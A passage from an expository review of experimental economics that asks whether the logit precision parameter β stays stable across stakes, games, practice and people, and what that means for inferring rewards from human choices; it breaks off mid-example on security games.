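In the four-action game, the logit rule can be fitted to just two actions, the inferior one and the one that beats it. This gives a β of about 2.6 per rupee at the lower prize and 0.3 at the higher one for the row players, and 1.2 and 0.5 for the column players. Doubling the prize would have halved β if errors had grown in proportion to payoffs. It fell by more than half in both groups, so their choices looked even less precise than proportional errors would imply.

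With only ten players in each role, a few confused students could produce much of this difference. The timing also suggests that players were experimenting rather than making random slips, since they tried the inferior action mostly in the first ten rounds and some groups returned to it in a burst later on. Mookherjee and Sopher also fitted a logit model in which people choose according to the average payoff they have earned from each action. Its coefficients varied considerably from game to game, with no clear pattern as the prize increased.

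### Risk and opponents also change with the stakes

Multiplying the payoffs may change more than the size of people's errors. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, asked people to make ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. Taking the safe lottery four times and then switching would maximise average earnings. People took it 5.2 times on average at these stakes, 6.0 times when Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs by 20, and 7.2 times when they multiplied them by 90.

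At the highest stakes, a typical person took the safe lottery in the seventh choice, even though it paid $169 on average and the risky one paid $245. If a researcher treats dollars as the payoffs, giving up $76 counts as a large mistake, and many such choices will produce a low β. But the person may have preferred the safer option and chosen it without error, so a β that falls as the stakes rise can reflect caution as well as noise.

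In games, the opponents' behaviour also matters. If everyone's prize goes up, a player may think harder and may also expect the opponent to think harder, and an experiment that raises both prizes can't separate these two effects. *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2023) uses an experiment designed to avoid both problems. An updated version from March 2026 adds a replication with a second group of participants.

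About 1,700 people in the United States each played one of two games once. Each action gave a 10% to 80% chance of winning a prize, depending on the opponent's action. Winners got $22 in one condition and $2.50 in the other, and everyone else got $2, so the extra money at stake was $20 or 50 cents, a factor of 40. Because the payoffs were chances of winning a fixed prize, risk aversion should not affect choices, at least in theory, since anyone who prefers more money to less should want the highest chance.

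In Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's experiment, participants saw the same numbers in both conditions and knew the prize their opponent was playing for. The opponents came from a separate group whose winnings didn't depend on the participant, so the experimenters could raise a participant's prize without changing the behaviour that participant faced.

A higher prize of their own led people to choose better:

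- In the simpler game, the share choosing the action that careful reasoning leads to rose by 20 percentage points, and the share choosing a clearly inferior action fell by 13.
- In the harder game, where the reasoning takes one more step, the share choosing the inferior action fell by 5 points, but the share reaching the solution didn't rise.
- Participants took about 45% longer to decide in both games.

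Nash equilibrium and models in which the only noise is in people's beliefs both predict that changing only the size of the payoffs won't change behavior. A higher prize also made participants' predictions about their opponents more accurate, so a measured β could rise even if they acted no more carefully on their beliefs. They seem to have acted more carefully as well, choosing the best action given their own stated beliefs 40–50% of the time at the low prize and 60–70% at the high one.

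Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves report that their fitted payoff sensitivity, the equivalent of β, is higher at high stakes. Their published choice frequencies show roughly by how much. The shortcut fit, applied to the groups in which both players had the same prize, gives these values per percentage point of winning chance:

| | 50 cents at stake | $20 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler game | 0.032 | 0.072 |
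| Harder game | 0.042 | 0.057 |

When the prize rose 40-fold, β per percentage point rose by a factor of 2.2 in the simpler game and 1.4 in the harder one. If errors had a fixed size in money, it would have risen 40-fold, to more than 1, and nearly everyone would have chosen the best action. Measured per dollar, β fell by factors of about 18 and 29. These figures are rough, because a model based on each participant's stated beliefs fits the choices much better than one based on what opponents actually did, but the increases are too far below 40-fold for that to matter much.

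The comparison suggests that stakes have some effect, unlike the results from Caltech and Delhi. It involved far more people and a much larger change in the prize. A difference between 50 cents and $20 on one decision is easier to notice than a difference between 5 and 10 rupees repeated 40 times.

### A month's income for a correct answer

Reviews of individual decision-making reach a similar conclusion. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies and found that higher pay most often left average performance unchanged, though it often reduced the variation. Higher pay did help on tasks where effort matters. They concluded that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives."

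Most of those studies involved small sums. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger ones with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, which was more than the 12,000 shillings the median participant earned in a month. Every task had a correct answer and is well known for the mistakes people make on it. In one pair of tasks, participants estimated the chance that someone with a positive test result is ill. In another pair, they decided which cards to turn over to check whether a rule held. One version was abstract, and the other was about enforcing the drinking age in a bar.

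Participants spent 39% longer on the questions when the bonus was 100 times larger. Accuracy hardly improved:

| Task | Correct at 130 shillings | Correct at 13,000 shillings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Chance of illness, given as probabilities | 11% | 8% |
| Chance of illness, given as counts of people | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% |
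| Card rule, drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. Another task measured how far an irrelevant number pulled people's estimates towards it, and the larger bonus didn't reduce the pull. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% between the standard and the very high bonus.

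In the drinking-age task, if we count answers simply as right or wrong, β would have to be about 75 times smaller at the high bonus than at the low one to explain why accuracy rose only from 59% to 62%. With a constant β, accuracy would have risen from 59% to nearly 100%.

The logit rule doesn't fit the questions with a tempting wrong answer. Across all conditions, 39% of the answers were correct and about half were the same wrong answer, which paid nothing. The logit rule with a positive β can't make an option that pays nothing more popular than one that pays. Participants chose the wrong answer because they believed it was correct, not because they were imprecise about which answer was worth more, and more effort rarely changed their minds. An extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. A β estimated on questions like these measures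 how many people know how to solve them, which has little to do with how closely the same people would follow their preferences between two summaries.

### Inferring a reward when β depends on its size

These experiments allow a rough comparison of how fast β falls:

| Comparison | Payoffs multiplied by | β per unit of money divided by |
|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and colleagues, Game A to Game C | 4 | 2.7 |
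| Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, simpler game | 40 | about 18 |
| Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, harder game | 40 | about 29 |
| Enke and colleagues, drinking-age task | 100 | about 75 |

If β were constant, every row of the last column would be 1. Instead, β fell in every row by most of the amount that proportional errors predict. People respond to higher stakes, but much less than the logit rule with a constant β predicts.

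This creates a circular problem for reward learning, because the right β depends on the size of the reward the system is trying to infer. The participant who chooses correctly 80% of the time at a gap of 2 points has a β of 0.69. Suppose the gap on the target task is 8 points and β falls as it did between Games A and C, to 0.25. The participant will choose the better option 88% of the time, and a learner that still assumes 0.69 will infer a gap of 2.9 points instead of 8.

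A learner could try to correct for this by assuming that β falls at a known rate as payoffs grow. If β falls 2.7-fold whenever payoffs quadruple, the log-odds of a correct choice grow only as the payoff gap to the power 0.28. To recover the gap, the learner has to raise the log-odds to a power of about 3.6, which magnifies any error in them. If the log-odds are 10% too high, the inferred gap is 41% too large. If β instead falls at the rate in the harder game of Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, the power is about 12, and the same 10% error makes the inferred gap about three times its true size.

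This correction assumes that β depends on the gap between payoffs. It may instead depend on their overall size, and experiments that multiply every payoff by the same factor can't distinguish the two, because both grow together. If one option is worth 100 points and another 98, β might depend on the 2-point gap or on the fact that the payoffs are around 100. In the second case, a calibrated β could still describe gaps of many sizes, as long as payoffs on the target task were about as large overall as those in the calibration. An experimenter could check this by changing the gap while keeping the average payoff the same.

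Experiments on stakes also leave the options otherwise unchanged, so they can't measure how much β changes when people judge written summaries instead of numbers.

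## The same model fitted to many different games

Games differ in the size of their payoffs, but also in how many options players have (two or five, for example) and how many times they play (once or fifty times). If β describes how precise people are, fits to different games should give similar values, at least when the payoffs are in the same currency.

In the 1995 paper that introduced QRE, McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs from other economists' experiments to 1982 US pennies and estimated β for each experiment. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, reproduced some of these fits and gives McKelvey and Palfrey's reported values for others. In a card game that Barry O'Neill ran in 1987, with four cards per player, β was about 1.3 per penny. In a game with five options per player, which Rapoport and Boebel published in 1992, it was about 0.25. If one of two options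 is worth a penny more than the other, a player with β = 1.3 picks it 79% of the time and a player with β = 0.25 picks it 56% of the time.

The stakes differed too little to explain this difference. Winning a round instead of losing it was worth about 9 pennies in O'Neill's game and 11 in Rapoport and Boebel's. If errors grew in proportion to the payoffs, β would be a fifth lower in Rapoport and Boebel's game, but it was four fifths lower.

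### One game over 52 rounds

McKelvey and Palfrey also used a matching pennies experiment by Jack Ochs. The row player won 4 units when Up met Left and 1 unit when Down met Right, and the column player won otherwise. In Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up 50% of the time and the column player chooses Left 20% of the time. Bland and Turocy fitted each block of rounds in two ways, by solving for the QRE and by the shortcut that takes the opponents' observed behaviour as given:

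| Rounds | Up, observed | Left, observed | β from solving for the QRE | β from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

For the last four rounds, the shortcut gives β = 0, meaning random choice, while solving for the QRE gives perfect rationality. Up earned the row players 1.14 units on average and Down only 0.72, yet they chose Down more often. The column players mostly chose Right, although Left would have won more often. Since both roles favoured their worse option, no positive β improves the shortcut's fit. Every QRE of this game has the row players choosing Up at least half the time, and the one closest to what people did is the Nash equilibrium, which corresponds to perfect rationality.

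The two methods nearly agree when players follow the model. Turocy simulated 100 experiments with a true β of 1.5 and 50 plays in each. The average estimate was 1.50 from solving for the QRE and 1.35 from the shortcut. A large disagreement, as in the first and last blocks, therefore suggests that the players weren't in a QRE. Estimates of β are also imprecise in small samples. In the simulations, estimates from solving for the QRE ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half fell outside the range from 1.05 to 1.88.

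### Whether β rises with practice

In Ochs's data, β fell slightly from the first block to the second, then doubled. The last block is too ambiguous to interpret. The effect of practice is clearer in other games, but it varies from game to game.

Westveld and Hoff (2018), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, re-analysed an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey with 58 students. In each game, two players take turns, starting with player A, who can take 40 cents, leaving 10 for player B, or pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player the chance to take the larger one, for up to four turns. Players who reason backwards from the last turn will take the money immediately, but most students passed at least once. Each student played nine or ten games, always against someone new.

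Games ended earlier as the students gained experience, by about 0.067 of a turn per game, or 0.6 between the first game and the tenth. To check that this wasn't chance, Westveld and Hoff shuffled the order of the games 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced a trend as steep. They then fitted a QRE in which β differs between the two roles and changes by a constant factor with each game played, and it fitted better than earlier models of the same kind. Because ending earlier is closer to the Nash equilibrium, the trend corresponds to a rising β.

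The rise in β may come from students learning how others play rather than from becoming more careful. A student who at first expects others to pass, and then learns that they often take, will end games earlier without being any more precise. Because QRE assumes that players already predict each other correctly, the fitted β will still go up.

A second experiment found hardly any trend in β. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) had students decide over 25 rounds whether to accept a bet when each side knew something the other didn't. Letting β drift upwards improved the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the observed choices) by less than 2 points, about the minimum needed for statistical significance. So a researcher who calibrates β on beginners can't assume that it will stay the same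 with practice or that it will rise.

### Two games that differ in one number

Goeree and Holt published an experiment in 2001 with two versions of matching pennies. They changed a single payoff, the row player's prize when Up meets Left, from 32 to 4.4. The payoffs are in units of 10 cents, with the row player's first, and people played each game once:

| | The 32 game | The 4.4 game |
|---|---|---|
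| Up, Left | 32, 4 | 4.4, 4 |
| Up, Right | 4, 8 | 4, 8 |
| Down, Left | 4, 8 | 4, 8 |
| Down, Right | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Share choosing Up | 96% | 8% |
| Share choosing Left | 16% | 80% |

In Nash equilibrium, the row players choose Up half the time in both games. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, worked out the β that each group's choices imply. For the row players in the 32 game, the steps are:

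- Up earns 32 when the column player chooses Left and 4 otherwise, so on average 0.16 × 32 + 0.84 × 4 = 8.48.
- Down earns 0.16 × 4 + 0.84 × 8 = 7.36.
- The payoff gap is 8.48 − 7.36 = 1.12.
- The odds of choosing Up were 0.96/0.04 = 24, and the logit rule sets the odds equal to exp(β × 1.12).
- So β = ln(24)/1.12 = 2.84 per 10 cents.

The same steps give the other three values:

| | The 32 game | The 4.4 game |
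|---|---|---|
| Row players' payoff gap | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| Row players' β | 2.84 | 5.09 |
| Column players' payoff gap | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Column players' β | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The column players' β carries over almost exactly, but this is a very easy case of transfer. Their payoffs were the same in both games. The only change was that nearly all their opponents chose Up in one game and Down in the other, so for the column players the second game was close to a mirror image of the first.

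The row players' β is 6 times the column players' in the 32 game and 12 times in the 4.4 game. If a researcher calibrated on the column players and used β = 0.45 to infer how much the row players in the 32 game preferred Up, the inferred gap would be 7.1 instead of 1.12. In the 4.4 game, β = 0.41 would give 5.9 instead of 0.48.

A single β fitted to both games still predicts the row players' choices poorly. Kovach and Tserenjigmid find that the best-fitting value is 0.63. With this value, the model predicts that 79% of row players will choose Up in the 32 game and 35% in the 4.4 game, but the observed shares were 96% and 8%. Its predictions for the column players, 19% and 68% choosing Left, are closer to the observed 16% and 80%.

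Some of this spread arises because the inferred β is the log-odds divided by the payoff gap, so when two options are nearly tied, a small error in the gap has a large effect on β. The published fit statistics imply 25 players in each role, so 4 column players chose Left in the 32 game. If 6 had chosen Left, the row players' β would have been 0.86. If only 3 had, Down would have been the better option and no positive β would fit.

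This is a general difficulty with games like matching pennies, because their Nash equilibrium makes each player indifferent between the options. The closer people's play is to equilibrium, the smaller the gaps in expected payoff between the options. A calibration task in which the experimenter sets the gaps directly avoids this problem.

Because they played only once, the row players also had to guess what the column players would do. If they expected an even split between Left and Right, the gap they perceived would be 12 in the 32 game and 1.8 in the 4.4 game, which implies β values of 0.26 and 1.36. Assuming this mistaken belief removes the largest β values but still leaves a fivefold difference between the games.

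### Options that stand out

Kovach and Tserenjigmid propose that some options attract people for reasons unrelated to their average payoff. In their model, a player treats such a "focal" option as though it paid a bonus, δ. The logit rule is otherwise unchanged:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × (payoff + δ if the option is focal))

They take Up to be focal in the 32 game, where it offers by far the largest prize, and Down in the 4.4 game, where it is nearly always at least as good as Up. Both of the column players' options count as focal, so the bonus cancels out and their β stays at 0.45 in the 32 game and 0.41 in the 4.4 game. The row players' choices then determine the bonus, δ. In the 32 game, 0.45 × (1.12 + δ) must equal ln(24), so δ = 5.93. The same calculation gives δ = 5.44 in the 4.4 game.

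For each game alone, this is two parameters fitted to two choice frequencies, so a perfect fit is no achievement. The evidence for the model is that both parameters come out nearly the same in the two games. Kovach and Tserenjigmid also fitted both games together and compared the models by AIC, a score that rewards fit, penalises extra parameters and is better when lower:

| Model | Parameters | β | Up, 32 game | Up, 4.4 game | AIC |
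|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | 1 | 0.63 | 79% | 35% | 89.3 |
| With one bonus for both games | 2 | 0.42 | 95% | 7.5% | 73.4 |
| With a bonus for each game | 3 | 0.43 | 96% | 8% | 75.4 |
| Observed | | | 96% | 8% | |

The parameter count leaves out the researchers' freedom to decide which options are focal. Kovach and Tserenjigmid limit this freedom with a rule based on regret, the amount a player could have gained by choosing differently. An option is focal if its largest possible regret is no greater than the average across that player's options. In the 32 game, the largest possible regret is 4 for Up and 28 for Down. In the 4.4 game, it is 4 for Up and 0.4 for Down. The rule therefore selects the same focal options using only the payoffs. The column players' two options have equal largest regrets.

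Kovach and Tserenjigmid also apply the model to three attacker-defender games that Holt and Palfrey published in 2024. In one game, defenders chose Up 59% of the time, although they lost an average of 5.35 with Up and 5.32 with Down. No positive β can explain this without focal options. With focal options and a single β of 0.41, the model closely matches the choices in all three games.

The bonus is large enough to be a concern for reward learning. In the 32 game it is worth 59 cents, while the real difference between the options is only 11 cents. The bonus and the reward enter the formula in the same way, so on a target task with unknown rewards, a system with the correct β would still infer a gap between Up and Down about six times its true size.

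### Risk aversion

Risk aversion can look like imprecision, as in the lottery choices that Holt and Laury studied. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) adds risk aversion to QRE by replacing each payoff x with a utility of x^(1−r). At r = 0 people care only about the average payoff, and higher values of r mean more risk aversion.

Goeree and colleagues designed a game to test whether noise alone could explain people's choices. Each player had a safe option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky option, which paid $3.70 or $0.10. They prove that without risk aversion, column players choose the risky option at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium, whether or not the errors follow the logit rule. In the experiment, column players chose it 35% of the time.

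Goeree and colleagues then estimated r and the noise for this game and for two earlier sets of experiments. They report the noise as μ, which is 1/β:

| Games | r | Noise (μ) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, three games | 0.42 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Safe and risky options | 0.44 | 0.150 | 6.7 |
| McKelvey and colleagues, four games | 0.43 | 0.042 | 24 |

Risk aversion (r) was almost identical across the three sets, while β varied 15-fold. Goeree and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures. Ochs, for example, paid people in lottery tickets, which have no obvious value in cents. Some of the 15-fold range therefore comes from differences in units, which don't affect r because it stays the same when every payoff is multiplied by a constant.

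Adding risk aversion helps within one set of experiments. McKelvey and colleagues varied the payoffs across four games, and a single β with r = 0.43 comes close to the average choices in all of them. Without risk aversion, β had to change from game to game.

Goeree and colleagues also had the players in their game choose between safe and risky lotteries with the same payoffs. These choices gave r = 0.31. Using this r and the noise from the lottery choices, they predicted play in the game close to the observed average. This is evidence of transfer between two quite different tasks, but it is stronger evidence for r than for β, because in this game changing the noise barely changes the prediction for risk-neutral players.

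Risk aversion stabilises β in one group of matching pennies games but makes it less stable in the two games from Goeree and Holt's experiment. At r = 0.43, the risky Up option in the 32 game has an average utility of 3.00 and Down has 3.10, so 96% of row players would have chosen the worse option. Kovach and Tserenjigmid calculate that the row and column players in this game could share one β only if they liked risk, with utility equal to money raised to the power 1.7. In the 4.4 game, no attitude to risk would let them share one β.

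### Averaging over people who differ

McKelvey and colleagues had considered whether pooling people with different βs makes β seem to change. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that the single β that describes such a group's combined choices between two options is lower than the group's average β. This fitted β is close to the average when the payoff gap between the options is near zero, and it falls as the gap widens.

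Suppose half of a group has β = 0.2 and the other half has β = 2, for an average of 1.1. Their combined choices look like this:

| Payoff gap | Correct choices | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 63% | 1.05 |
| 2 points | 79% | 0.66 |
| 8 points | 92% | 0.30 |

The fitted β falls by more than two thirds as the gaps grow, because the precise people soon stop making mistakes and the remaining errors all come from the careless ones. A researcher who calibrates β on a group facing small gaps and then applies it to a task with large gaps will overestimate how precise the group's choices are.

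A mixture of different people can't explain the pair of games with prizes of 32 and 4.4. Any mixture should choose the better option more often when the gap between the options is larger. The row players chose it 96% and 92% of the time with gaps of 1.12 and 0.48, but the column players chose it only 84% and 80% of the time with gaps more than three times as large.

### Seventeen games played by the same students

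Comparisons between experiments mix differences between games with differences between participants. Rogers and colleagues avoided this by having the same 74 students at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Los Angeles play 17 games. The students played each game once against randomly chosen opponents.

Fitted to each game separately, β was between 0.12 and 0.18 per point in eight of the 17 games. In four others it was between 0.05 and 0.08. The remaining values were 0.03, 0.42, 0.98 and, in two games, infinity. When one option is 10 points better than another, β = 0.05 implies that people choose it 62% of the time, and β = 0.18 implies 86%.

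The best single value of β for all 17 games was 0.10, but Rogers and colleagues reject the hypothesis that one value fits them all. A common β still improves the log-likelihood by 137 points over random choice, about 70% of the 195-point improvement from fitting β separately to each game. β seems to vary across these games, but not arbitrarily. Most estimates are within a factor of four of each other, though a few are very different.

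The outliers show how much β can depend on the estimation method. In the game with β = 0.98, students chose between options A, B and C, and 63% chose C. In the best-fitting QRE, the expected payoffs of the three options are within 2 points of each other, so β has to be large to explain why so many students preferred C. But against the choices students actually made, B's expected payoff was about 2 points higher than C's. Applying the shortcut to the same published frequencies gives a β of roughly 0.06.

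Since the same people played all 17 games, a fixed trait can't explain the spread. To test whether differences between people matter, Rogers and colleagues also let β differ between players, within a range around the average. This didn't significantly improve the fit in any single game. Across all 17, the improvement was significant but small, recovering 9 of the 58 points lost by using a common β. But their range was symmetrical, so it couldn't represent a group in which most people are careful and a few guess.

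They had more success by changing what players believe. In another version, players differ in precision and each assumes that everyone else is less precise. Fitted to all 17 games with one set of parameters, this version recovers about 28 points. Letting its parameters vary from game to game improves the fit by a further 71 points, so they aren't stable either.

In this experiment, β varied far more between games than between people, the opposite of what we would expect if it were mainly a personal trait. Much of the variation between games presumably comes from factors the model leaves out, such as mistaken beliefs, attention and attitudes to risk, since β is the only parameter that can adjust to them.

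### What it takes to make the noise stable

The best argument for a stable β is that researchers have been fitting models that leave out some influences, and that the noise left over in a richer model might be the same everywhere. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), tests this argument. It makes no assumption about the shape of the errors or about how people value money, and lets both differ from person to person. It does assume that both stay the same for each person when the payoffs change, which is the invariance that Haile and colleagues considered a strong assumption.

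The usual tests of QRE were unreliable in simulations. When the simulated players did follow QRE but the researcher assumed the wrong error distribution or was wrong about how players value money, a test meant to reject QRE wrongly 5% of the time could do so more than 90% of the time. Earlier rejections may therefore be stronger evidence against the logit rule than against QRE itself.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then ran a matching pennies experiment with varying payoffs. They could reject QRE for 70% of participants under the usual assumptions and for 30% under the flexible model. For most people, the results are therefore compatible with noise that stays the same across payoffs, but they don't prove it, since a flexible model is harder to reject.

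However, the errors that Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated don't follow the logit rule. Very small and very large errors were both more common than the rule implies, and moderate ones were rarer. If errors have this shape, β should depend on the payoff gap. It should be higher when the gap is narrow, because many errors are too small to reverse even a modest difference, and lower when the gap is wide, because an occasional error is large enough to reverse it. The whole distribution of a person's errors would then stay the same across games, but a single β can't summarise it.

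Participants also chose the option at the top of the screen too often. The logit rule cannot represent this preference, so a researcher who fits it will attribute part of the preference to noise. Under the logit rule, the data strongly rejected the assumption that people value money in proportion to its amount. With flexible errors, that assumption worked about as well as a curved utility function, though people may have been risk-averse at higher payoffs. Some of the risk aversion that other researchers find with the logit rule could therefore result from using the wrong rule.

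These richer models gain stability by adding parameters. Kovach and Tserenjigmid's model adds one bonus and a rule for deciding which options are focal, and Goeree and colleagues' model adds r. Hoelzemann and colleagues' model requires an entire error distribution for each person, which takes many choices to estimate. Each model is still testable, because it can fail to fit several games with the same parameters. But the researcher has to know which influence is missing, and it differs across the examples above.

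For reward learning, each added parameter also has to transfer. A researcher could calibrate r on lotteries, and its similar values in three sets of experiments are encouraging. A preference for the top of the screen is easy to remove by randomizing the order of the options. A bonus for focal options is harder to handle, because the regret rule identifies them from the payoffs, which are what the system is trying to learn on the target task.

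## Using one fitted value to predict choices in unseen games and lotteries

When Rogers and colleagues fitted one β to all 17 of their games, it captured about 70% of the improvement from fitting a separate β to each game. But they scored it on the same choices they had used to fit it, and a researcher who calibrates β needs it to work on tasks outside the calibration data. One fitted value could pass a test on new tasks even if β varies from game to game, as long as the variation matters less than everything else that makes choices hard to predict.

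### Ten experiments on one scale

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten published experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They converted every payoff to expected cents because the experiments used different payment schemes. In several experiments, a point gave a 1% chance of winning about $2, which they counted as 2 cents. In another, a point was worth 40 cents but only one of the 18 games counted for payment, so they valued it at 2.2 cents. This conversion assumes that a 1% chance of $2 motivates people as much as 2 cents for certain.

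They split the games at random into ten groups, fitted each model to nine and scored it on the tenth, rotating until every group had been the test group. They repeated this with ten different splits. All the choices from one game stayed in the same group, so the models were always tested on games outside the fitting data, though that data often included other choices by the same people. The score was how many times more probable the held-out choices were under the model than under random choice.

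The models' ranking by fit matched their ranking by prediction on held-out games only 45% of the time. One model ranked 5th on the games used for fitting but 14th on the held-out games.

Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model in all but two of the datasets, even after Wright and Leyton-Brown assumed that people sometimes choose at random. They had to assume this because, in 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one participant chose. The best-fitting version treated well over half of all choices as random.

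QRE predicted choices better than Nash equilibrium in most datasets. It predicted better than models of limited reasoning in five datasets and worse in five others, including the pooled data. The limited-reasoning models assume that some people choose at random, others respond as if their opponents choose at random, and others think a step further. One of these models, the cognitive hierarchy model, has no β, because everyone who doesn't choose at random picks what looks best.

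Models that combined both ideas did best. Adding a single β, shared by everyone, to the cognitive hierarchy model raised its score on the pooled data from about 10⁹⁰ to 10¹¹⁰. The scores are this large because they multiply the model's improvement over random guessing across about 1,400 held-out choices. For a typical choice among three options, random guessing gives the option the person chose a probability of 33%. The cognitive hierarchy model gives it about 39%, and adding β raises this to about 40%, so a single β improves predictions for unseen games only slightly.

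The best value of β was 0.20 for each cent of payoff, at which people choose an option worth 10 cents more 88% of the time. But the model assumes that a third of people choose at random, so this β describes only the two thirds who think at all. If the whole group chose between two options 10 cents apart, 76% would choose the better one, and a researcher fitting the plain logit rule would get a β of 0.11. A β taken from one model can therefore be wrong in another, even for the same people.

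The pooled data give a precise estimate of β only because they contain so many choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that the fitted values varied relatively widely between individual experiments. They suggest starting with 0.20 and recommend refitting β for each application, because different groups of people behave differently.

### When β depends on the complexity of the game

A larger study, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), measured how much less accurately a single β predicts choices than a β that changes from game to game. It used 2,416 computer-generated games, each with two options per player and payoffs from 1 to 50 cents. About 4,700 people each played 20 games, once each, with a new opponent every time and no feedback, which gave about 39 choices per game.

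The simplest of their models assumes that people treat their opponent as random, dislike risk to some degree and follow the logit rule with one β. In a second version, a neural network reads the payoffs of each game and outputs a β for that game, while the rest of the model stays the same. Zhu and colleagues then tested both on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. The errors below are the square roots of their mean squared errors, in percentage points of the share of people choosing an option:

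| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 41 points |
| One β for all games | 14 points |
| A β for each game | 11 points |
| Neural network that predicts choices directly | 8.5 points |

With about 40 people per game, chance alone would produce an error of roughly 6.5 points, so the last model is close to the best possible. Letting β vary reduced the squared error by 37%. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and the direct neural network 100%, Nash equilibrium scored 24% in the original experiment. The model with one β scored 82%, and the model with a separate β for each game scored 91%. Letting the number of reasoning steps and people's beliefs about their opponents' noise vary as well raised the score to 97%. Variation in people's own noise mattered more than variation in those beliefs.

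With a score of 82%, one β seems good enough for many predictions but less suited to inferring rewards. The typical error of the model with one β is about 13 percentage points after removing the part due to chance. If the model predicts that 80% of people will choose the better option but the true share is 67%, a learner using the same β to infer payoffs from the true share would estimate a payoff gap about half as large as the real one. If the true share is 93%, the estimated gap would be nearly twice as large as the real one.

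Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of the games that made choices noisier. Choices were noisier when:

- the game took more steps of reasoning to solve
- a player's payoffs varied more
- a player's largest possible payoff was higher
- a player's largest payoff was high compared with the opponent's
- the better option depended more on what the opponent did.

They were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff.

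The last feature in the list can change β while the payoff gap stays the same. Suppose option A pays 5 whatever the opponent does, and option B always pays 4. A is better by 1 point, which is easy to see. Now suppose A pays 10 or 0, depending on the opponent, while B still pays 4. Against a random opponent, A is still better by 1 point on average, but the player has to weigh a gain of 6 against a loss of 4 relative to B. The logit rule with one β predicts the same accuracy in both cases.

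Zhu and colleagues found that people's choices were noisier in games with larger prizes, though the researchers had expected larger prizes to make a game easier. This finding fits the experiments on stakes, in which β fell as payoffs rose.

The feature with the most weight was the difference between a player's largest payoff and the opponent's. Players who stood to earn more may have given up some money to be fair, which would appear as noise in the model because it assumes people care only about their own payoffs.

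These results suggest transferring a rule that predicts β from a task's features instead of transferring a single fitted value. But the features account for only about a third of the variation in fitted β, and computing any of these features requires the payoffs, which are unknown on the target task.

Response time and self-reported confidence can be measured without knowing the payoffs. People took longer on the games that the features marked as complex and were less confident in their choices. The correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so each measure explains about 6% of the variation in complexity. A learner could use these measures to identify roughly which choices to trust less, but not to set β for a particular choice.

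### Human attackers and new payoffs

Security researchers have already used β the way reward-learning researchers would like to use it. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with few guards decides how often to protect each target, and an attacker who has studied the schedule picks one target. Early systems, such as one for Los Angeles International Airport, assumed that attackers always make the best choice. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) proposed planning against attackers who make mistakes, including those who follow the logit rule.

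Their longer study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013), tested this with an online game. Participants chose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that three had guards. They could see how likely each gate was to have a guard and what they would win or lose there. For example, a gate with a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3 was worth 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points on average.

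Yang and colleagues first estimated β at 0.76 per point from an earlier experiment's data. To see how varied that experiment's payoffs were, they generated 1,000 random payoff sets and sorted them into four clusters by how good each set was for the two sides and how much the sides' interests conflicted. The three earlier sets they reused all fell into the same cluster, so they added one new set from each cluster. They used the β of 0.76 to help choose sets on which the competing models recommended different defences.

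Before their later experiments, they fitted β again to the choices of 80 people, each of whom played 35 games. The resulting defences earned significantly more than those of Cobra, the best earlier method. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues call the logit approach the leading one, based on the experimental evidence.

But a defence can succeed even when its β is wrong. Suppose a defender has one guard for two gates. An attacker wins 8 points at gate 1 or 4 at gate 2 if the gate has no guard, and loses 3 points at either gate if it does. The defender loses whatever the attacker wins, and nothing if the guard is there. The true β is 0.38, half of the 0.76 that the defender might assume:

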